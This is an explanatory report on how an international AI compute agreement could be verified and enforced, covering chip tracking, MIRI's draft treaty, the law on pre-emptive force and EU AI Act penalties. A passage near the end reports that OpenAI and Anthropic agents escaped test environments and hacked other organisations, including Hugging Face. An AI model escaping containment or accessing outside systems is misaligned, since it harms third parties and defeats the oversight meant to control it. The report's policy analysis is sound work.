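# Enforcing an international AI agreement: who could penalise violations, and how

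## What an AI compute agreement would bind, and what each government controls

An AI compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit or monitor compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It might cap the size of a single training run, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform). It might instead require each state to declare its big data centres and admit foreign inspectors, or it might pause some kinds of development. The United States and China have no such agreement, and both governments have resisted calls for a slowdown.

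Even if the two powers made an agreement, no existing body could compel either of them to keep it. Each can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and no international court can hear a case against either without its consent. Penalties would have to come mostly from the other power, from the few states that supply advanced chips and the machines for making them, and, where the violator is a company, from each government's own law.

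### Four kinds of violator

"Violation" covers very different kinds of events, and a penalty that works against one violator may be useless against another. Here, "party" means a state that has joined the agreement.

1. A party's government. It signs, and then runs a secret project of its own, perhaps in a military data centre, or quietly tells a favoured company to carry on.
2. A company or researcher within a party. The government means to keep the agreement, but somebody on its territory hides a training run or buys smuggled chips.
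3. A non-party state. It never joined, and it hosts the work that the parties have forbidden at home.
4. A party that withdraws openly. It gives notice, leaves, and builds in plain sight.

Responsibility for a violation can be hard to assign in practice. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, mentions accusations that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3, trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. The dispute is about American export rules, but if a compute agreement covered the same alleged conduct, it would be unclear whether to penalise the company, the Chinese government, which may or may not have known, or a host state that may never have signed the agreement.

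### Detecting a large training run

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement is anything that anyone does to deter, stop or punish a violation. A state may know that its rival is cheating and still have no useful way to respond. But enforcement against secret violations requires verification, because without it penalties would fall on compliant and cheating states alike, and nobody would gain anything by complying.

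A developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a unit for counting AI compute, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that, so the run needs about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days. During that month the site would draw something like 140 megawatts, which requires substations, power lines and a great deal of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and grid operators can meter the electricity.

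From outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. An operator can also split a training run among ten sites of 14 megawatts each, with some loss of efficiency, so that no single site stands out. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites would also miss most of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a July 2026 list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, of more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction. Together they come to about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 per cent of deployed AI compute.

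Another method is to count chips as they leave the factory and follow them. The count could start in Taiwan, where firms package nearly all advanced AI chips, and customs records show where many of them go next. The method's weakness is smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the institute estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. One clue was that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

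The gap between the low and high ends of that estimate is 1.3 million chips, thirteen times the number needed for the month-long run above. The estimate also appeared four months after the period it covers. Trade data can show afterwards that chips went missing, but it can't reveal a one-month run while it is happening, and enforcement depends on catching violations while others can still respond. For that, the parties would need inspectors inside the buildings, informants among the staff, or chips that report on their own use.

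### Who holds the chips, the researchers and the models

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and its lead over China is widening. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 72 per cent of the AI compute that the world acquired from 2022 to mid-2026, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 10 per cent. Its share by number of chips is higher, at about 18 per cent, but its chips are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces the same estimate by year, puts the American share at 60 to 63 per cent annually between 2022 and 2024 and at about 72 per cent in 2025.

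That leaves under a fifth of the total for every other country combined. A non-party that wanted to host forbidden work would start from a small base and would have to buy nearly everything from suppliers that the two powers can pressure. This is somewhat reassuring about non-parties, but not about the two powers themselves.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The institute estimates that 660,000 smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which implies that China as a whole had about 2 million. Washington could apply a cap on compute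 through a handful of listed companies that are already subject to American law. In China, a good part of the compute covered by the cap was smuggled in, and neither government can fully track it.

The United States and China are much closer in models than in chips. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch data, appears to credit the United States with 104 notable language models in 2025 and China with 62, while South Korea, the next country, had 9. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database. Heffernan cites a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and best Chinese models in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank,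 that the overall American lead is about six and a half months. The lead looks similar in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai and the best model whose weights anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

A lead that short matters for enforcement because it affects the response window, which is the time others have to act before a breakout succeeds. A breakout is an attempt, secret or open, to gain a decisive lead by breaking the agreement. If the United States paused and China secretly did not, China would catch up in about half a year at its present pace. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should be worth about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training their own models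 on the outputs of American ones. A paused America would release nothing new to copy, so China would probably slow down after catching up. If the United States cheated instead, it would start ahead and with far more chips, so China's response window might be shorter than America's.

Researchers are harder to count and harder to bind. TRT Haber's *ABD ve Çin arasındaki yapay zeka yarışı* reports that most top AI researchers took their first degree in China, but that the United States remains the main place where the most qualified work, including a large share of those trained in China. American laboratories thus depend on people over whom Beijing may have some influence through family and citizenship. Either government can forbid researchers on its soil to work on a given project, but researchers who leave take their knowledge with them.

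Each government can license data centres on its own territory, cut off their electricity, seize equipment and prosecute executives. It can't do this in the other country. American officials can't enter a data centre in Guizhou, demand its logs or arrest its engineers, and Chinese officials can't do so in Texas. A government's main power abroad is to withhold what it or its companies supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A government loses most of this leverage once a chip has been sold or a developer has published a model's weights.

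Withholding also needs the consent of other suppliers. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. According to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Dutch foreign minister said on a visit to Beijing that export controls were his country's own decision, and he opposed an American bill to tighten them. An American plan to penalise China through the supply chain therefore depends partly on Dutch agreement.

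### What international law allows by default

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that hasn't joined would not violate it by training a giant model. The International Court of Justice likewise decides disputes between states only where both have agreed to its jurisdiction, in advance or for the case at hand. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, after Nicaragua had sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The two could agree to a clause in a compute agreement that sends disputes to the Court, but if the loser ignored a judgment, the winner would still have to take it to the Security Council.

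Without a court, the injured state has to respond to a violation itself, mainly through countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows an injured state to take against the state that wronged it. If China broke a compute agreement, the United States might suspend an unrelated duty it owes China, such as a tariff commitment. The standard statement of the rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. The countermeasure may not involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It must aim to bring the other state back into compliance and end when that happens.

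The injured state decides for itself whether a violation occurred, and it does so at its own risk. If it has the facts wrong, its countermeasure is itself a breach, and the other side may respond in kind. Countermeasures are therefore quick and easy to begin, but poorly suited to the ambiguous evidence that chip counts and satellite images provide. Both governments could easily claim to be the injured party.

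Two other responses carry less legal risk. A state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or declining to sell goods that no treaty obliges it to sell. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it doesn't require a violation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty also entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. The rule is more cumbersome when there are many parties, because every party except the violator must agree to end the treaty for everyone.

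Of the four violators, these rules fit a cheating government best. A state answers for a company's conduct only if it directed or controlled the company, or if it had promised to prevent such conduct and failed, which is a good reason to write a duty of prevention into the text. If a party withdraws by the treaty's own procedure, its conduct after the exit takes effect no longer breaches the treaty, and other states can respond to that conduct only with retorsion. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. States still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, but the dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear device in October 2006.

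States have also not settled whether a third country that was not itself injured, such as the Netherlands, could break a promise to China in order to punish a violation against the United States. The Commission left that question open in 2001. Supplier states could still join in lawful export refusals, but anything stronger would need a clause in the agreement.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the only binding international treaty devoted to AI. It sets no limit on compute and no fines or other penalties. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it that month. China took no part in drafting it. The convention obliges parties to protect rights when public bodies, or companies acting for them, use AI, and to report periodically to a conference of the parties. Parties settle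 disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention does not cover national defence.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing began from an unpromising position and have set no limits on AI development and no penalties. In September the heads of leading American laboratories called for a slower pace, and President Trump said that the warnings were exaggerated (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), his reason is that he sees AI leadership as a contest with China. Responding for Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. He spoke of strengthening safeguards and of the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*,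 2026).

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with a modest agreement. The two governments' texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or before November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would tell the other.

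Even this would require arrangements that a compute agreement would also need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to it, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without reports from its own laboratories, a government would have little to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

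On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved in the decision. VOA observed that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". The understanding is oral and each side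 describes it differently, so there is no text to enforce, and it does not cover compute.

On 20 November Trump went further and said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. This was a change of tone for a president who had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Shenzhen summit. The statement may lead to actual guardrails, but so far Trump has only announced them at a press conference.

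Pressure for limits has since grown in the United States and met open resistance in China. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models, and the heads of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, replied that "Development is paramount". Gao does not speak for the government, but his view is close to how it acts.

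At the same forum, there was little visible sign that the September agreement was working. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted the two governments to put the channel into practice, and said this meant aligning their definitions of an AI accident and deciding which incidents each must report.

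## A draft treaty on superintelligence: its penalties and who votes on them

Governments have not published enforcement clauses for a compute agreement, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They describe their numbers as guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft is still useful because its deadlines, voting rules and penalties can be tested against a violation by Washington or Beijing.

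### What the draft forbids

The draft treaty's central rule is that no party may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or allow one on its territory. Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first open all the training code and data to the coalition's technical body, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The cap on further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP.

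The draft also controls where chips may be kept. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site, and governments have 120 days to move their clusters into such sites. The draft sets the limit at 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could hide a cluster under the limit but could not use it to break the training cap in any practical time. Other articles restrict research on training methods and chips, and leave each government to punish its own researchers.

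Under the draft's definitions, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove what the run was for. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and allows military force to prevent its development if that force is "necessary and proportionate". Yet a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 280,000 H100-hours on the authors' assumptions, which costs less than $1 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

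These thresholds date from mid-2025 and are probably out of date. The draft sets the cap slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, to leave a margin for better algorithms. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 with about a ninth of the compute, well below the cap. The research restrictions are meant to stop this trend, but they can't do so until the agreement is in force. The head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

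The draft treaty also lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That judgement may go out of date sooner than the numbers. In a talk that month, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) warned that if AI systems came to do most AI research, inspectors would have to find out what people were using the models for. That is much harder than finding chips or interviewing a few thousand researchers.

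### A suspected violation, step by step

Suppose American analysts conclude that an apparent aluminium smelter in Guizhou houses 10,000 H100-equivalents that China never declared. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China and informs two bodies: the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation.

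If the United States is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council for help. The Council may order documents from the technical body, hold closed sessions with experts, or approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. China would then have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties could watch the site, and their officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

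Even if everyone cooperated, inspectors would arrive about six days after the notice, plus however long the Council took, for which the draft sets no deadline. The 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, before China had to acknowledge the complaint. The procedure therefore can't stop a run that only just breaks the cap. It has a better chance of stopping a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same chips almost four months. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips would finish that run in 12 days, though it would take about a month in the slower number format that developers more often use. They hope the deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before using force, and they admit that the five days may need to be shortened.

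If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's name for sabotage, seizure and military strikes. The first two measures bind the violator, but the Council has no means of its own to enforce them. A call for sanctions is not binding. Governments that impose sanctions bear the cost themselves, and the draft has no arrangement for sharing it.

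### How the accused can block the case

All of this depends on the Council acting, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Challenge inspections and all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. Article III does not define "proactive", and Article XI has no separate voting rule, so a lawyer might argue that a finding of violation is a judgement about facts and doesn't need consensus. The more natural reading is that findings and penalties do need it. No clause requires an accused member to abstain. China could therefore block an inspection of the smelter and, if the evidence came out some other way, block a finding that it had violated the treaty. The United States could do the same for a site in Texas.

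The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A council of two can't copy this rule, because if the accused has to step aside, the accuser is the only member left and rules on its own complaint.

The draft's treatment of evidence also helps an accused great power. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing, but the same article obliges it to protect whistleblowers' identities. If a Chinese engineer reported the hidden cluster, these duties would conflict, and the draft has no rule for which one prevails. The engineer would be safer going straight to an American embassy, which the draft also permits.

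The veto does less harm at declared sites, where inspectors are always present and need no vote to see what is happening. At these sites, the consensus rule also lets each power penalise the other informally. American inspectors can refuse to approve any Chinese run above 10²² FLOP, and Chinese inspectors can do the same to American runs. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States could keep lithography machines from China without proving a violation. But withholding permission works only on a government that needs it, and China already has the chips in its smelter and would not apply for approval to use them.

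The arrangement could work well against a weaker state. If the hidden cluster were in a small country, the United States and China could agree on an inspection, a finding and penalties, and the accused would have no vote. The Council may invite other parties to debate but need not let them decide. The draft would deny nearly all chips and chip-making equipment to states that never join, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes in a post that imports of their AI services also be banned. States that join would get access to supervised chips, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. These terms could persuade a country that depends on the two powers for trade. The Council can also admit more members, but each would have a veto.

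### The earlier draft, with majority rule

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI draft, proposed a different Council. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its authors cautioned that they were not well versed in international law. The Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten others that the parties would elect by region for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto.

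| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 15 | The United States and China at first |
| Vote for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Vote for a finding and penalties | Majority | Consensus, on the natural reading |
| Can Washington or Beijing block these alone? | No | Yes |
| Can one party use force without a vote? | Yes | Yes |
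| Amendments to the main text | No party may object | Consensus of the Council |
| Notice before withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |

Under the earlier rules, eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection of the smelter in Guizhou, and the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. China could still block a vote if it and five other members stayed away, because the Council needs ten members present to do business. That is harder than casting a veto, but a country with China's trade ties might manage it.

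It is doubtful that either great power would accept such a Council. In the commentary on the later draft, Scher and colleagues write that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests, and that authority over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI. Before either draft appeared, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States should accept no binding limits on AI at all, because governments cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, and rivals would use American restraint to catch up. Monitoring requires deep access to models, data and code, which the MIRI drafts demand, but McBride and Thierer doubted that any government would give foreigners such access.

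The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft treaty borrows from, is a counterexample. The United States, China and Russia all joined it, even though its 41-member Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority and no member has a veto. But none of the three had much need of chemical weapons by then, and the American law that carries out the convention still lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The United States and China regard AI as far more important to their security than chemical weapons, so each would probably want at least as large an exception, which would in effect be a veto.

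Majority rule would not by itself produce a penalty either. If eight members found China in violation, the United States and the supplier states would still have to impose one. A collective finding might make it easier for the Dutch or South Korean government to join in, because it could cite a ruling rather than an American accusation. The later draft gives up this benefit to get the two powers to sign. That is probably the right choice, because an agreement without them would leave out most of the world's AI compute, but it means the Council can't restrain them.

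### Force without a vote

Article XII, which is almost the same in both drafts, lets any single party take Protective Actions without prior approval from anyone, including the Council. There must be "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The party may then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware and buildings by military means. If China vetoed the inspection in Guizhou, the United States could decide for itself that its evidence was credible and act.

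The article allows force only as a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the accused great power would also have a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same order, with sanctions first and narrow cyber or military operations only if other methods fail. Emergencies are exempt from this sequence, and because a training run can finish quickly, a government could call most cases an emergency. The attacker must limit its action to stopping the AI project, may not annex territory or change the regime, and must publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop. It must also keep civilian harm low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise misuse, but under the later draft the United States or China could veto the finding if it were the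 attacker.

Parties also agree to treat "measured" Protective Actions as unprovocative and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. But a government under attack would presumably decide for itself that the action was not measured. Oddly, the promise does not cover the milder steps that should come first. Read literally, the treaty would let China retaliate against American trade restrictions but not against a measured American missile strike.

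The authors give several reasons for stating the threat of force explicitly, when most treaties leave it unspoken. They think the threat is essential to deterrence and works better when everyone knows in advance what triggers it. It must deter even a government that sincerely expects superintelligence to be beneficial, because shared fear alone would not restrain such a government. A written clause can also limit the use of force, whereas an unwritten understanding lets governments set their own limits. They also argue that leaving force out of the treaty would not prevent attacks, because no treaty could stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its safety.

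### Is pre-emptive force lawful?

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. The exceptions, as Carayannis and Draper summarise them, are self-defence and military measures that the Security Council endorses. The drafts rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". They claim that the scale and speed of the danger may require a state to act before any attack.

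Many governments accept that a state may defend itself before an imminent attack begins. The traditional test comes from an 1841 letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster about a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run fits this test badly because it is not an attack, there may be no intention to attack, and the expected harm depends on a prediction about what the finished system would do.

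MIRI's best reply is that if superintelligence would kill everyone soon after its creation, the last chance for states to defend themselves would come during training, so a rule that made them wait would prevent any self-defence. This reply is good if the premise is true. But a government that puts the danger at one per cent, or believes its engineers have it under control, would regard the strike as aggression, and would have strong grounds for doing so if the training run had only just crossed the 10²⁴ cap. The legal dispute therefore depends on the factual dispute about AI risk, which a treaty would need to have settled already.

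Past practice does not support the drafts much. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence, and the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Two years before the drafts, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international ban backed by air strikes on rogue data centres. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of that article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that no treaty known to them allowed force against a non-member that had not attacked first, and that Osirak was no precedent because it was unlawful. The commenter still thought Israel had made the right decision. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, only as evidence that governments sometimes do such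 things. After the 1998 bombing, inspectors did not return to Iraq for almost four years.

A treaty clause could strengthen the legal case for attacking states that sign it, because a state may consent to acts on its territory that would otherwise be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years in advance still counts once the government objects. The clause does not remove the rights of states that never signed, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. An attack on a non-party would therefore need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence. This makes the drafts' legal basis weakest against small non-parties, which the great powers could also attack most easily.

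### Escalation and pretext

The larger problem with using force against the United States or China is that both have nuclear weapons. If the United States struck data centres in Guizhou, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether the attack was really limited to chips. The authors expect that parties could shut down most data centres without much collateral damage, so they did not require governments to place them away from cities. This seems optimistic for a missile strike, though perhaps less so for a cyberattack on the cooling system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on similar sabotage without any treaty.

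The threat is also hard to believe when the violation is small. Few people in Beijing would expect Washington to risk a nuclear war over a training run that cost less than $1 million, even if the draft presumes that the run was aimed at superintelligence. The threat becomes more believable as the project grows, but by then there is less time to act on it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges another danger, that governments with their own chips may give up on the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a violator.

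A government might also use the clause as a pretext. The limits on annexation and regime change are clear enough, but the attacker judges whether the evidence is credible before anyone else has reviewed it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that its own inspectors later found had ended years before. Data centres leave even more room for error or bad faith than weapons factories do, because forbidden training is hard to recognise from outside. A public statement of reasons might embarrass a government that attacked on false grounds, but it would come after the attack.

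### Leaving the agreement

Both drafts contain almost the same withdrawal clause. A party may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must send all its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment to places the coalition approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence.

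For the United States, this would mean giving up nearly all of its AI compute. A government willing to do that would have little reason to leave the treaty, and one that left in order to race would keep its chips. The later draft also seems to let a departing power keep its Council seat until its withdrawal notice expires, so it could veto every proposed destination for its hardware. The only way to comply would then be to destroy the hardware.

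Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make barriers to exit effective, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger options, such as chips that a foreign government could switch off, or placing key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. They left these out in favour of what they call minimal deterrence. Without these options, the notice period protects the other parties only if the departing government observes it. A government that expelled the inspectors and kept 100,000 chips running could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month, eleven months before a lawful withdrawal would take effect. If sanctions were too slow, the other power would have to choose between attacking and resuming its own development.

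## National and EU law: penalties on companies and researchers

The Executive Council in MIRI's draft could declare a government in violation, but it could not fine a company or jail an engineer. Arms-control treaties nearly always leave such penalties to governments, which have the police, prosecutors and courts and rarely let foreigners try their citizens. A treaty requires a state to follow the rules and to make everyone under its authority follow them.

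### The Chemical Weapons Convention model

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the usual model for national penalties. It requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime (text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The criminal law must also cover the party's citizens when they are abroad. Parties must give each other legal assistance, and each must name a national authority as the contact point for the others.

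Congress passed the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. Prosecutors later used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car door and letterbox. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover a local assault. The treaty applied to Bond only through the American statute, so its effect on her depended on how American courts interpreted that statute.

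Many governments have not passed the laws they promised under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, tracks these laws in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 130 of its 193 parties had reported laws covering all the basic measures, which include penalties and their extension to citizens abroad. Another 36 had reported partial laws, and 27 had reported none. Only nine of those 27 answered the OPCW's latest request for an update. Most of the 27 probably have no chemical weapons to worry about, but if compute laws had similar gaps, a developer could choose to work in a country because it had no such law.

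A compute agreement that copied Article VII word for word would have another gap. The duty to apply criminal law abroad covers citizens but not companies, so the United States would have no duty under that clause to prosecute an American firm that ran forbidden training through a foreign subsidiary staffed by foreigners. Scher and colleagues address part of this problem in their draft by forbidding parties to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have a duty to stop it.

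### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act has penalties specifically for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or about eleven days of sales.

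Losing the European market would hurt more. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission normally starts with a request for documents. A developer can be fined for a false or incomplete answer, and if the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for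 information* notes that the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The most serious case so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, and the Commission had not penalised either company.

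OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so about five months will have passed before the Commission opens a formal case. A fine would take longer, and the company could then challenge it in court. This pace may be tolerable for a regulator that wants companies to improve their safety procedures, but it is too slow to stop a training run that ends in a month. At most, the fine could deter the next one.

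The Commission may also lack authority over training. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models only once they are on the market, not during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts agree with the lawyers, a developer could train any model without obligations under the Act until it put that model on the market.

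### A European seller and a secret project

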